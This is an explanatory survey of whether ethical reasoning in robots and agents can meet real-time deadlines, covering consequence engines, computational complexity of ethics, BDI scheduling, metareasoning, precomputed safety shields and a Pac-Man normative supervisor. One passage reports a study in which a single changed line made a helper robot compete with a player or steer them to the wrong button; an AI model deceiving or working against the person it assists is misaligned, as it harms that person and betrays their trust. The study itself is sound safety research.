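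Winfield and colleagues decided against adding a rule for choosing between the two proxy humans because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and that engineers should not settle it for convenience. That is a good reason not to rank people by, say, age, but a weaker reason not to make the robot finish a rescue it has begun, since the robot could pick the first person at random. They did not test this approach, so it is unclear how many of the 14 failures it would have prevented.

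Prediction can make a robot safer when the robot doesn't face such a conflict. Blum and colleagues sent a robot with a consequence engine down a corridor where five other robots were moving at random. The robot ran 8 to 10 simulations per time step, and the engine classed an action as dangerous if it would bring the robot within 22 cm of another. According to Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots*, the average "danger ratio" fell from about 20% with simple obstacle avoidance to zero with the engine, though the robot travelled slightly further and took a little longer.

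The other robots in the corridor had no engines. When Winfield's group had two robots with engines approach each other, they passed smoothly in four runs out of five. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight on, and both turned into the same space. They briefly dodged back and forth, as people do on a pavement, before getting past each other. Both engines had finished on time, but each robot's decision made the other's prediction wrong.

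### Testing fewer actions

Later versions of the robot tested far fewer actions. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two humanoid NAO robots. One had an "ethical layer" that predicted and scored outcomes, while the other stood in for a person. The layer considered at most five places to go. Two were marked locations in the arena, one of them dangerous, and the other three were points along the other robot's predicted path. The layer dropped any that its own robot could not reach before the other one did.

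The simulation was simpler too. It moved both robots in straight lines, stopped them if they came within half a metre of each other, and measured how far each ended up from the danger. A formula turned this distance, d metres, into a safety score between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)

A proxy human who would finish 25 cm from the danger scores 0.5, and one who would finish 50 cm away scores 0.92. If an action would leave the proxy human with a score of 0.75 or less, that score alone determines the action's rank, regardless of the robot's own safety or its orders.

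The layer ran about once a second. Vanderelst and Winfield kept the list of points short to avoid delays, and they cite research suggesting that people consider only two or three strategies at a time. But the robot can't choose a point that is not on the list. In one rescue, the layer dropped a point the robot could not reach in time, which left four. A better place to intercept the proxy human might have been between two of them, although the points moved as the layer updated its prediction, so the robot had more chances.

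An earlier version of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), also discusses replacing the simulation with stored links between actions and outcomes. A delivery robot could, for example, look up what happens when it takes a package to a particular room. This would probably need less computing, but a simulation can handle situations the robot has not met before.

To prevent needless changes of course, the layer intervened only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This does not seem to have prevented them. Winfield's 2018 paper reports five runs in which a NAO with identical code faced two proxy humans in danger. In three runs, it set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield attributes this partly to the robot's ability to choose a new action about once a second, and calls the robot "pathologically indecisive".

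A check can keep pace with a robot's actions while enforcing the wrong values. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield gave a NAO robot the task of helping a player find the correct one of two buttons. They then changed one line of the scoring code to make the robot compete with the player or direct the player to the wrong button. The checking layer evaluated the same five actions about once a second in every case, so the change in values had little effect on the time it needed.

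### A layer that proposes its own actions

A check that can only veto actions can't make a robot rescue anyone, because a robot on its way to a charging point would not normally propose stepping in front of a pedestrian to protect them. The 2014 robot avoided this problem by testing every point on its grid. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) doubt that this would work in most settings, where there are too many possible actions to test. They gave the ethical layer its own planner so it could propose actions the rest of the robot had not considered.

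The experiments also used NAO robots. The main controller proposed two places to go, and the layer simulated both. If either kept the proxy human far enough from danger, the layer chose between them. If neither did, the planner added three points along the proxy human's path, starting with the earliest one the robot could reach in time. The layer simulated these too, then ranked all five.

This saves work when nothing is wrong, but it makes the check slowest in an emergency. The layer then runs five simulations instead of two, and it can't start the last three until it has judged the first two. Measurements from ordinary operation would not include this delay, so designers need to time the emergency case separately.

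Bremner and colleagues also replaced the layer's single combined score with comparisons between options that put the proxy human's safety first, then obedience to orders, then the robot's own safety. They took this order from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a convenient test. The change makes the robot's reasons easier for people to follow, but it takes more computing. Comparing each option with every other takes 20 comparisons for five options and 870 for thirty, so the method suits a short list.

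Like its predecessor, the layer ran about once a second. The researchers found by experiment that this rate was fast enough for the task and did not overload the NAO's controller with requests. A faster simulator might therefore not have made the robot respond sooner.

The robot's predictions of travel times were not entirely accurate. In one demonstration, it reached the proxy human from the side instead of meeting it on its path, and the rescue worked only because the layer kept updating its plan. The researchers then added a rule for when the proxy human is still far from danger. Among otherwise equal options, the robot should choose the point where it would wait longest for the proxy human to arrive. With this rule and smaller safety distances, the robot met the proxy human on its path. The researchers showed only one run of each version, so this is more an illustration than a measurement,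 but the rule is useful because a robot that arrives early can tolerate a late or inaccurate prediction.

Because the ranking rules are explicit, Bremner and colleagues could test them exhaustively before the robot ran, so the testing does not delay the robot in use. A program checked that the layer respected the order of priorities for every combination of inputs. On a desktop computer, checking each property took 43 to 52 seconds with two options. With three, it took 64 to 76 hours, even after the researchers had excluded inconsistent inputs. They considered three enough because the planner adds three options, although the layer ranked five in the rescue experiments. The tests show that the layer ranks its options correctly given its predictions, but those predictions can still be wrong or late.

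The proxy human in these experiments walked at about 2 cm per second, so it moved 2 cm between rounds. The layer would have to complete a round every 12.5 ms to keep a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second from moving further than that between rounds. A real robot might not need such precision, since it could leave more space around people. But it would also have to find them without markers and predict behaviour far less regular than walking in a straight line.

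In the 2025 talk, Winfield said that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that none probably would be for some years. Winfield described machine ethics, the attempt to build ethical rules into machines, as basic research by a very small community. The ethics of the people who design and use robots seemed a much more pressing concern, given how quickly driverless cars, care robots and smart toys were developing.

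## Can ethical reasoning be guaranteed to finish before a deadline?

The ethical robots described so far kept to their schedules because their designers let them consider only a few options. Without such a limit, nobody can guarantee that ethical reasoning will finish in time, because the work can grow much faster than the problem. Designers can guarantee a timely answer by capping what the agent considers, or by having it use whatever answer it has at the deadline. Either way, the answer may be worse than one reached with more time.

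### How hard problems grow

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the input. A problem is called tractable if some method can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² for an input of size n. The tractable yes-or-no problems form the class P. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check within such a limit, even if finding them takes longer. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so if one NP-hard problem were tractable, every problem in NP would be too. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

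*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies results of this kind to problems from three ethical traditions. Most of the theorems come from earlier work in computer science. The analysis mainly concerns exact answers, because a theory that requires an agent to bring about the best outcome doesn't ask for just a fairly good one. It also assumes that each problem has precise inputs and a precise goal, which real dilemmas often lack.

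### Comparing outcomes

Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes. Stenseke begins with an agent that can query a perfect predictor for the moral value of any action it might take. To pick the best of n single actions, the agent makes n queries, so doubling the number of actions only doubles the work.

The number of plans to compare grows much faster when a plan can include several actions, because the value of a combination may differ from the sum of its parts. For instance, two medicines might each help a patient but do harm together. With four possible actions and no repeats, the agent has 15 combinations to compare, or 64 plans if the order matters. If it knows nothing about how the plans' values are related, it can't skip any of them, even if P turns out to equal NP, because the one it skips could be the best.

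The table gives the count for ten possible actions, again without repeats, assuming that each plan takes 1 ms to evaluate.

| Most actions in a plan | Ordered plans to compare | Time at 1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 820 | 0.82 s |
| 4 | 5,860 | 5.9 s |
| 5 | 36,100 | 36 s |
| 10 | 9,864,100 | 2.7 hours |

In half a second, the agent can compare every plan of up to two actions. A computer a thousand times as fast would raise that limit only to six actions.

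Real agents have no perfect predictor, so they must also estimate what causes what. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, with probabilities for each effect. In Stenseke's example, based on the trolley problem, holidays and rain affect how many train operators are at work and how stressed they are, which in turn affects the chance of a runaway trolley. The network has eight yes-or-no variables, so a computer can go through all 256 combinations almost instantly. But calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard for networks in general, and so is approximating them.

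The difficulty depends on the network's shape as well as its size. In a chain, where each variable affects only the next, the work grows as n × v² for n variables with v possible values each. Twenty yes-or-no variables take about 80 steps, whereas checking every combination would take more than a million. Another fast method gives approximate answers if the network has no probabilities close to zero. This restriction is awkward for a safety check, since the disasters it is meant to prevent are often very unlikely.

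Planning is harder still if the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Over a fixed number of steps, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a tractable amount of memory. Computer scientists expect such problems to take too long to solve even if P = NP. If the agent must plan with no limit on how far ahead it looks, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

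### Following duties

In duty-based ethics, whether an action is right depends on the action itself, so an agent that had stored the right response to every situation could look it up in roughly constant time. Stenseke points out that this works only if the agent recognises the situation correctly and the stored response is right in every instance of it. The list could also be enormous, since thirty yes-or-no facts that might matter would produce more than a billion situations to cover.

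A general principle can replace the list, but it takes more work to apply. Stenseke considers the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. An agent that consults only its own preferences needs n × p checks for n actions and p preferences. Under this version, a judge could never send anyone to prison, because the judge would not want to be imprisoned. Including the preferences of o other people raises the number of checks to n × p × o. For two actions, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, this is 80 billion checks. The number is large but grows slowly enough to count as tractable. The main difficulty is that the calculation assumes the agent already knows what everyone wants.

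Stenseke cites a 2020 analysis by Lindner and colleagues that compares ethical principles as tests of a finished plan. Checking the plan against duties takes time proportional to the size of the input, while the utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete. Duties are not always this easy to apply. Some formal logics of obligation and permission are tractable, but the one Stenseke describes is tractable because it allows only very simple statements. A richer logic, which can express who brought something about, is undecidable.

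Both duties and consequences are harder to work out when the agent has to predict what others will do, because they may be predicting the agent in turn. If the agent considers four models of the others at each of four levels of "what I think you think", it must solve 256 planning problems, each PSPACE-complete. Stenseke therefore rejects the common view that duties are always easier to compute than consequences.

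### Learning good character

Virtue ethics is about character, which people develop through practice. Nobody has a computational description of a whole human character, so Stenseke analyses only the learning. An agent might, for example, learn from actions that people have labelled courageous or not, and then classify new ones.

According to the No Free Lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible pattern in the data. This assumes that every pattern is equally likely, which makes past experience useless as a guide. If designers can narrow the possibilities to H candidate rules, a much more encouraging result applies. The number of examples that is enough to learn from is

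n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

where ε is the error rate the designers will accept and δ is the chance that the learner fails to achieve it. With 1,000 candidate rules, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, about 230 examples are enough. A million candidates need only about 370.

The formula assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that new cases come from the same source as the examples. It also leaves out the time the learner needs to find a rule that fits the examples, and for some kinds of rule this search is NP-hard. However, most of this work can take place before an agent with a deadline has to act.

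### What a worst case means for everyday cases

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is right if a perfect machine must find the exact answer to every problem of these kinds, because some of them are undecidable. But a particular robot may still meet its deadline. A worst-case result shows that some inputs take too long as problems grow, and the robot's inputs may be small or easy. For example, the agent with four possible actions can compare all 64 of its plans in 64 ms.

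Stenseke makes the same point about small inputs and adds that many NP-hard problems stay manageable as long as one feature of the input is small. Conversely, a tractable problem can take far too long to solve. A method that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps counts as tractable, but it needs more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps even when n is 2.

An engineer therefore can't use growth rates to determine whether a check will meet its deadline. The engineer needs a limit on the size of the input and a worst-case time for each step. If an agent never considers more than four actions and never takes more than 1 ms to evaluate a plan, its comparison will always finish within 64 ms. But this guarantee covers only the four actions on the list, and the right action may not be among them. Choosing those four actions also needs a time limit.

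### Why ordinary BDI agents have no time limit

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) explains the three parts of a belief, desire and intention (BDI) agent. Beliefs are what the agent knows from observation or from other agents, desires are the goals it would like to achieve, and intentions are the goals and plans it is working on. A care robot might believe that a patient has missed a dose of medicine, have the goal of getting the patient to take it, and intend to fetch it.

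An ordinary BDI agent updates its beliefs from its sensors, selects the goals that now apply, chooses a plan for each, carries out the next step and starts again. Nothing in this cycle limits how long a stage can take. If the agent has no stored plan for a goal and must search for one, the number of possibilities can grow as it does in the table above.

Traldi and colleagues note that popular BDI toolkits let programmers run a task at a set time but leave time out of the agent's decisions. The agent cannot work out whether it can meet a deadline, so when the processor is overloaded, its actions are late.

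### Scheduling by deadline

Traldi and colleagues gave their layered agent the two safeguards described earlier: it runs the most urgent task first and reserves processor time for irregular tasks.

Suppose a robot's motor control uses 70% of a processor, and its designers reserve 20 ms in every 100 ms for ethical reasoning. The total load is 90%, so the motor control still meets its deadlines. A piece of ethical reasoning that needs 50 ms of computing gets 20 ms in the first period, 20 ms in the second and the last 10 ms in the third, so it finishes within 300 ms. If it needs 5 seconds of computing, it takes up to 25 seconds. The reservation keeps the reasoning from delaying the motor control, but it can't guarantee when the reasoning will finish unless someone knows the worst-case computing time.

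The researchers tested their agent in a simulated video game where robots collect resources and deliver them to a warehouse. In one run, the agent had planned for a single robot, which took 10 time units per move. The player added a second robot at time 15. The agent registered it at time 20, when the current move ended, then dropped the old plan and made a new one that used both robots.

The log shows the new plan starting at time 20 as well, as if planning had taken no time. The paper acknowledges that its system leaves out the time the agent spends searching for plans and running its reasoning cycle. The simulation therefore can't show whether the agent would have finished deliberating by a deadline. The paper also acknowledges that the system can't react to an outside event until all the tasks already on its schedule have finished.

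In another run, the planner produced a plan for two robots to work in parallel and reach the goal in 600 time units. The plan gave each robot only one action at a time and met all the planner's constraints. But the scheduler found that the plan could not run, because the combined actions at the fourth step needed more computing capacity than the agent had. Catching this in advance is better than missing deadlines halfway through, but the agent still has no workable plan, and the system doesn't count the time spent searching for another. Traldi and colleagues describe individual scenarios like these and do not report how often the agent met its deadlines.

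### A guaranteed reaction time

By contrast, Georgeff and Ingrand (1989) say in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* that an earlier system, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), always has "a guaranteed upper bound on reaction time". Like a BDI agent, PRS has beliefs, goals, a library of plans and a set of current intentions. They applied it to faults in the small thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation.

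The guarantee depends on keeping the basic cycle very simple. Each plan has a condition for its use, such as a particular alarm. PRS compares these conditions directly with its current beliefs and goals, without making any deductions. If an alarm signals low pressure in a fuel tank, PRS can find the plan for low pressure by direct matching. Working out from several other readings that the tank must be leaking would be a deduction, and could take much longer.

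PRS can still make deductions, but it does so in special plans that Georgeff and Ingrand call metalevel plans. It uses them to choose between suitable plans, change the order of tasks, or work out how much reasoning there is time for. Metalevel plans may take any amount of time, but PRS can interrupt them when something happens. If it has no such plan for a decision, it follows a fixed default. For instance, when a suspended task's condition comes true, PRS by default starts that task at once and suspends whatever is running.

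The bound therefore applies to how soon PRS reacts, not to how soon it finishes a difficult decision. In an ethical agent built this way, a rule such as "stop if a person is within one metre" could be part of the fast matching, as long as the sensors supply the distance. Weighing one person's safety against another's would need a metalevel plan, which might not finish in time. The agent would follow its default in the meantime, so the designers need to choose that default as carefully as the reasoning.

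Even the fast part needs limits before anyone can calculate the bound. PRS has more matching to do as it gains plans and beliefs, so the designers would have to cap the number of both.

### Answers that improve with time

Most planners return no answer until they finish. In 1988, the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term *anytime algorithm* for a method that can stop at any moment and return an answer, with answers that tend to improve the longer it runs. A route planner might start with any route that reaches the destination and keep looking for shorter ones. Designers can measure how the quality rises with time, and the agent can use the resulting curve, called a performance profile, to estimate how much another tenth of a second would improve its answer.

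Kanazawa and Dean (1989), in *A Model for Projection and Action*, applied a similar idea to predicting uncertain causes and effects. They used approximate methods to guarantee a fixed response time, which made the agent's predictions less accurate. The agent also re-evaluated its decisions continuously so that it would not keep following a plan that new information had made outdated.

An anytime algorithm can meet any deadline that leaves time for its first answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will be good. A route that is 10% too long is still usable, whereas an unfinished ethical judgement may be badly wrong.

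### What is a half-finished ethical verdict worth?

Whether ethical reasoning can be guaranteed to finish before a deadline depends partly on what the agent is checking. Suppose an action has to pass 20 rules and the deadline arrives after 12. If one of the 12 forbids the action, the agent can reject it without checking the other eight, because they can't make it acceptable. If none of the 12 forbids it, one of the other eight still might. If each of those has an independent 1% chance of forbidding the action, the chance that at least one does is about 8%. Checking the most serious rules first reduces the harm that a missed violation is likely to do.

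Stopping early works less well for rules with exceptions, because an exception the engine has not yet checked can reverse the answer. If the care robot's engine ran out of time partway through its exercise rule, the robot might encourage a patient when it should suspend the session and alert a nurse. Encouraging a patient who is in pain could be worse than not responding.

An agent that stops simulating too early can also miss rare harms. If an action causes serious harm once in 1,000 cases, an agent that runs 100 random simulations of it has about a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and could wrongly conclude that the action is harmless. It would need about 3,000 simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

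An agent searching for the best option can at least act on the best one it has found by the deadline, but someone still has to decide how good that option must be. Stenseke gives the example of a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation has a value of 50. Whether 50 is acceptable is an ethical question that can't be answered with a performance profile.

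### When to stop thinking

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two artificial intelligence researchers, proposed a general rule for stopping around 1990. An agent should go on computing only while it expects the improvement in its decision to be worth more than the delay. The net value of a further computation is

V = E[U(a<sub>new</sub>)] − U(a<sub>now</sub>) − C

where a<sub>now</sub> is the action that the agent would choose now, a<sub>new</sub> is the one it would choose after the computation, U is the value that it expects from an action, E is the average over the computation's possible results, and C is the cost of the delay. If V is positive, the agent should compute further. If it isn't, the agent should act.

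Suppose a delivery robot can either continue past a person or take a detour. It estimates a 25% chance that the person will step into its path. Continuing is worth 10 points if they do and 90 if they don't, for an average of 70 (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10). The detour is worth 60 either way, so the robot would currently continue.

A simulation lasting 0.2 seconds would reveal what the person is going to do. The robot would then continue if the way was clear and take the detour if it wasn't, averaging 82.5 points (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60). The simulation improves the decision by 12.5 points. If each second of delay subtracts 20 points, the 0.2-second delay subtracts 4, so V is 8.5 and the robot should run the simulation. If each second subtracts 100 points, perhaps because the robot is blocking an ambulance, V is −7.5 and the robot should act at once.

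A computation has value under this rule only if it might change what the agent does. If the detour were worth just 5 points, the robot would continue regardless of the simulation's result, so running the simulation would waste time, even though it would make the prediction more certain.

The same reasoning shows when to stop an anytime algorithm. In the following example, each tenth of a second of delay costs 15 points.

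| Time spent | Quality of the answer | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.2 s | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.3 s | 87 | 45 | 42 |
| 0.4 s | 93 | 60 | 33 |

The agent should stop after 0.2 seconds. The next tenth of a second would improve the answer by 12 points but cost 15.

An agent has to estimate the probabilities and values in the formula, which also takes time. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by considering one computation at a time. This can make an agent stop too early, because two computations may be valuable only together. For example, the robot might need to know both that the person will step out and that the detour is clear before changing course.

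People could also object to the rule itself when the decision is ethical. If each second of delay subtracts 100 points, the robot should continue under the rule despite a 25% chance that someone will step into its path. A person who believes that a robot must never take such a risk would reject this answer, however accurate the estimates. Designers could give a collision a far lower value, or prohibit the robot from continuing until it has checked the path. Stenseke treats the choice between a fast answer and a better one as an unresolved moral problem. The formula doesn't resolve it, because someone has to decide how bad a second of delay is compared with an injury.

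### How often should an agent reconsider?

Even a plan that is ready on time can become outdated while the agent carries it out. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should stop to reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid designed for such experiments. *Introducing the Tileworld*, published the year before, hypothesized that the best way for an agent to manage its reasoning depends largely on its environment. In Kinny and Georgeff's version, holes appeared and disappeared, and the agent scored points by reaching them in time.

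They compared "bold" agents, which finished a plan before making another, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step. All the agents scored a smaller share of the available points as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

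The comparison also depended on how long planning took. If a plan has ten moves of one time unit each and planning takes four units, a bold agent reaches the hole after 14 units. An agent that replans before every move needs 50, and the hole may well be gone by then. If planning takes only a tenth of a unit, replanning before every move adds less than one unit.

Agents that replanned when something relevant happened, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, did better than agents that pressed on. Noticing that a hole has gone is much quicker than replanning, so an agent can check at every step and reason at length only when that is likely to matter. PRS allows a similar choice. Georgeff and Ingrand explain that it behaves cautiously if its metalevel plans apply often and boldly if they apply rarely.

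These experiments measured performance in points, and missing a hole did little harm. In a safety check, an outdated plan can injure someone, which is a reason to reconsider more often. But reconsidering can also cause a failure, as it did when Winfield's robot chose again every half second and dithered.

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how quickly its surroundings change. As a rough example, suppose the agent loses 4 points to delay each time it reconsiders and 50 points if it follows an outdated plan. Reconsidering is then worthwhile once there is more than an 8% chance that something important has changed. If such changes happen at random about once every 100 seconds, the chance reaches 8% after about 8 seconds. If they happen about once every 10 seconds, it takes only 0.8 seconds. An agent that needs a full second to reconsider can't keep up, because each new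 plan is due for another check before it is finished.

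## Can the ethical reasoning be done before the moment of action?

An agent that has no time to reason when it acts could do the reasoning earlier and store the results. Philosophers discussed this idea long before anyone built robots. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and its critics objected that nobody has time to work out an action's effects on everyone's happiness before acting. Mill (1861), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism*, replied that people have had "the whole past duration of the human species" to learn what theft and murder tend to lead to, so someone tempted to steal doesn't have to work it out afresh. Mill compared the resulting rules to the Nautical Almanac, a yearly book of tables of the positions of the sun, moon and stars, which sailors take to sea because they can't do the astronomy on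 deck.

Mill thought people could keep improving the rules and needed to go back to the principle of happiness only when two rules conflicted. Storing rules therefore greatly reduces the reasoning needed on the spot but doesn't eliminate it.

### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) developed this into a two-level theory. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they examine a case in full detail and look for a judgement they could accept whichever person's place they were in. Hare imagined an "archangel" who knows everything and reasons instantly, and so needs only critical thinking, and a "prole" who can't think critically at all. Real people are a mixture of the two, and should use critical thinking, when they have time, to choose the principles that will bring their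 everyday conduct closest to the archangel's.

Lack of time is only one of Hare's reasons for having such principles. People under stress also bend their reasoning to suit themselves, for example by deciding that a convenient lie does little harm. And without stored responses, nobody could learn a skill. Hare compares a person without them to a driver who must decide from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

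The best principle to store may not be the most accurate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes between the good that comes of people acting on a principle and the good that comes of their intending to. A rule that allows adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it correctly, but it could do less if people are quick to convince themselves that their marriage is over. Similarly, "enter unless the patient is distressed" is a better rule for a robot than "always knock and wait" only if the robot can recognise distress.

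### Moral first aid

Dennett (1986), in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, argues that Mill's almanac analogy is too optimistic. Astronomers can calculate their tables from a theory they agree on, but no ethical theory has that kind of acceptance or a workable method of calculation, and nobody has derived everyday moral rules from one. Dennett instead compares ethics to a weather bureau with a perfect forecasting program that takes a month to predict tomorrow's weather, so the forecasters rely on red skies and aching joints.

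To show how people decide when they can't consider everything, Dennett imagines a philosophy department that has promised a fellowship to the best applicant and receives 250,000 applications. At an hour each, reading them all would take 125 people a year. Dennett's colleagues tended to suggest much the same solution: make a first cut using something easy to check, such as grades, draw lots to get down to 50 or 100 finalists, then read those applications carefully and vote. This process will almost certainly miss the best candidate, but the department can finish it. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of approach satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Dennett thinks all decisions under time pressure work this way.

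People also need something to end deliberation. Dennett calls remarks that do this, such as "But that would be murder", conversation-stoppers. The rules behind them might not hold up under endless questioning, but Dennett defends rules on the modest ground that they work to some extent, while having none doesn't work at all. A fixed prohibition in a robot's program is useful in the same way, because it can settle a question without further search.

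### When a stored rule doesn't fit

Hare accepts that stored rules can fail in cases nobody foresaw. Every new situation differs from earlier ones in some way, and an agent can't tell from a learned principle whether the difference matters. When two rules conflict, the agent can tell that something is wrong, but it gets no such warning when a single rule applies where it shouldn't.

When critics reject a principle because of unusual cases, Hare asks how common those cases are. In a few crashes, a seat belt makes things worse, for instance by trapping an unconscious driver in a burning car. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is still rational to wear one. The size of the harm also matters. With those proportions, wearing a belt would do more harm than good only if the average harm in the bad cases were more than 19 times the average benefit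 in the others.

This is a good answer to someone who rejects a rule because of one imaginable exception. It helps less with unforeseen cases, because nobody can estimate how often they will happen. The proportions can also change from place to place. For example, a driver crossing a frozen lake may be safer without a seat belt, in case the ice breaks.

An agent could instead return to critical thinking whenever a rule seems not to fit. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that one person could both live by rules and think critically about them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his objection, people can't feel the full force of a principle while regarding it as only a way to produce good results. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics and the overall aim at the same time. Engineers can largely avoid Williams's problem by putting the rules in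 one program and the slower reasoning in another. But the second program takes time, so the agent faces the same deadline in the cases where the stored rules are least reliable.

### A shield as a table

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute in advance is the closest thing in engineering to Mill's almanac. In its simplest form, it is a table that lists the allowed actions for every state the system can be in. While the system runs, the check only has to look up the current state.

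Suppose a robot moves around a floor of nine squares, with columns A to C from west to east and rows 1 to 3 from north to south. It can stay where it is or move one square north, south, east or west. There is a stairwell at C3, and the robot must never fall into it. C2 is a steep ramp, and a robot that drives onto it rolls down into the stairwell whatever it does next. A program can compute the shield like this:

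1. Mark C3 as unsafe.
2. Mark any square from which every action leads to an unsafe square. This adds C2.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. Here it stops at once, because the robot can stay put on all the other squares.
4. For each safe square, list the actions that don't lead to an unsafe one.

| Robot's square | Allowed actions | Action the shield removes |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Stay, east, south | None |
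| B1 | Stay, west, east, south | None |
| C1 | Stay, west | South, onto the ramp |
| A2 | Stay, north, south, east | None |
| B2 | Stay, north, south, west | East, onto the ramp |
| A3 | Stay, north, east | None |
| B3 | Stay, north, west | East, into the stairwell |

A check that looked only one move ahead would let the robot drive from B2 to C2, since the ramp itself is not the stairwell. The shield was built by working out the consequences to the end, so the robot can avoid this mistake without spending time looking ahead when it acts.

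The difficulty is the size of the table. If a person is walking around too, the table needs an entry for every combination of the robot's square and the person's, so it has 81 entries instead of nine. An action is allowed only if it is safe whatever the person does next. The following figures are for a 10-by-10 floor, with one bit for each of the five actions.

| Who is on the floor | States | Size of the table | Time for one pass at a million states per second |
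|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 100 | 63 bytes | 0.1 ms |
| Robot and one person | 10,000 | 6 kilobytes | 10 ms |
| Robot and three people | 100 million | 63 megabytes | 100 seconds |
| Robot and five people | 1 trillion | 625 gigabytes | 11.6 days |

Halving the width of the squares would multiply the number of states for the robot and three people by 256. Looking up an entry stays fast as long as the table fits in memory, but computing and storing the table soon become impractical. Designers can merge similar states or leave out details, but the cruder model may forbid harmless actions or miss dangerous ones.

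In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) argues that the usual logic for specifying shields works well for simple safety constraints but less well for legal and ethical norms, which have exceptions, permissions and definitions that depend on context.

### A prover that filters actions

Rules of that kind can be written in advance and applied at each step by a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules and facts. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) uses this method on an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man. Pac-Man collects food in a maze while two ghosts wander around. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and eating a ghost earns 200 points. The researchers added an ethical rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

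The supervisor is a blocking check that works as a pre-shield. At each step, it translates the positions in the maze into facts, and the prover works out which actions are prohibited. Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2,3) and an edible ghost is at (2,4). The prover concludes that the ghost is within range to the north, so moving north counts as eating a ghost and is prohibited. The agent then picks the best of the remaining actions.

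Neufeld and colleagues found that generating the rules about positions again whenever the positions changed took less time than giving the prover every possible rule at once. Preparing more in advance can slow a check down if the program then has to search through all of it.

Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies*, timed the prover on a laptop. It took 1.1 ms on average and 97 ms at most, rarely with more than 50 rules. If every action was prohibited, the supervisor looked for the least bad one by scoring each action as the number of norms it would apply minus the number it would defeat. This took 45.6 ms on average and up to 114 ms. Like the ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues built, the supervisor is slowest when the agent is already in trouble. The delay doesn't matter in Pac-Man, because the game advances in turns. A motor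 controller with a 10 ms interval could fit in the average 1.1 ms check but not the slowest ones.

An agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate 1.74 of them per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it, while the share of games won hardly changed (90.9% and 90.7%). The remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped, usually with edible ghosts on both sides. The supervisor considers only the next action, so it doesn't steer Pac-Man away from such traps.

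The researchers tried to prevent these cases by also forbidding the squares with power pellets, so the ghosts would never become edible. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. One reason was that the agent had learned to play without this rule. When the supervisor removed its best move, the next best was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost caught it.

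### Moving the prover into training

An agent that learns the rules during training can take them into account when it plans. In the work on provable compliance, Neufeld penalised the agent during training whenever the prover showed that its action was prohibited. The agent learned to predict future penalties separately from future points, and chose its actions by giving the penalties either a large weight or strict priority. Both methods produced the same behaviour in a small version of the game, with 15 squares and one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

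| Training | Prover checks each action during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Training with penalties removed five-sixths of the violations and added no check during play. But the agent still ate a ghost in roughly one game out of seven, which would be far too often if the rule protected people. The prover nearly eliminated violations, but with it, an agent that hadn't trained with the rule won far fewer games. Combining the two methods worked best. Neufeld compares the agent trained without the rule to a car that has to turn back when it reaches a private road, though it could have taken another route from the start.

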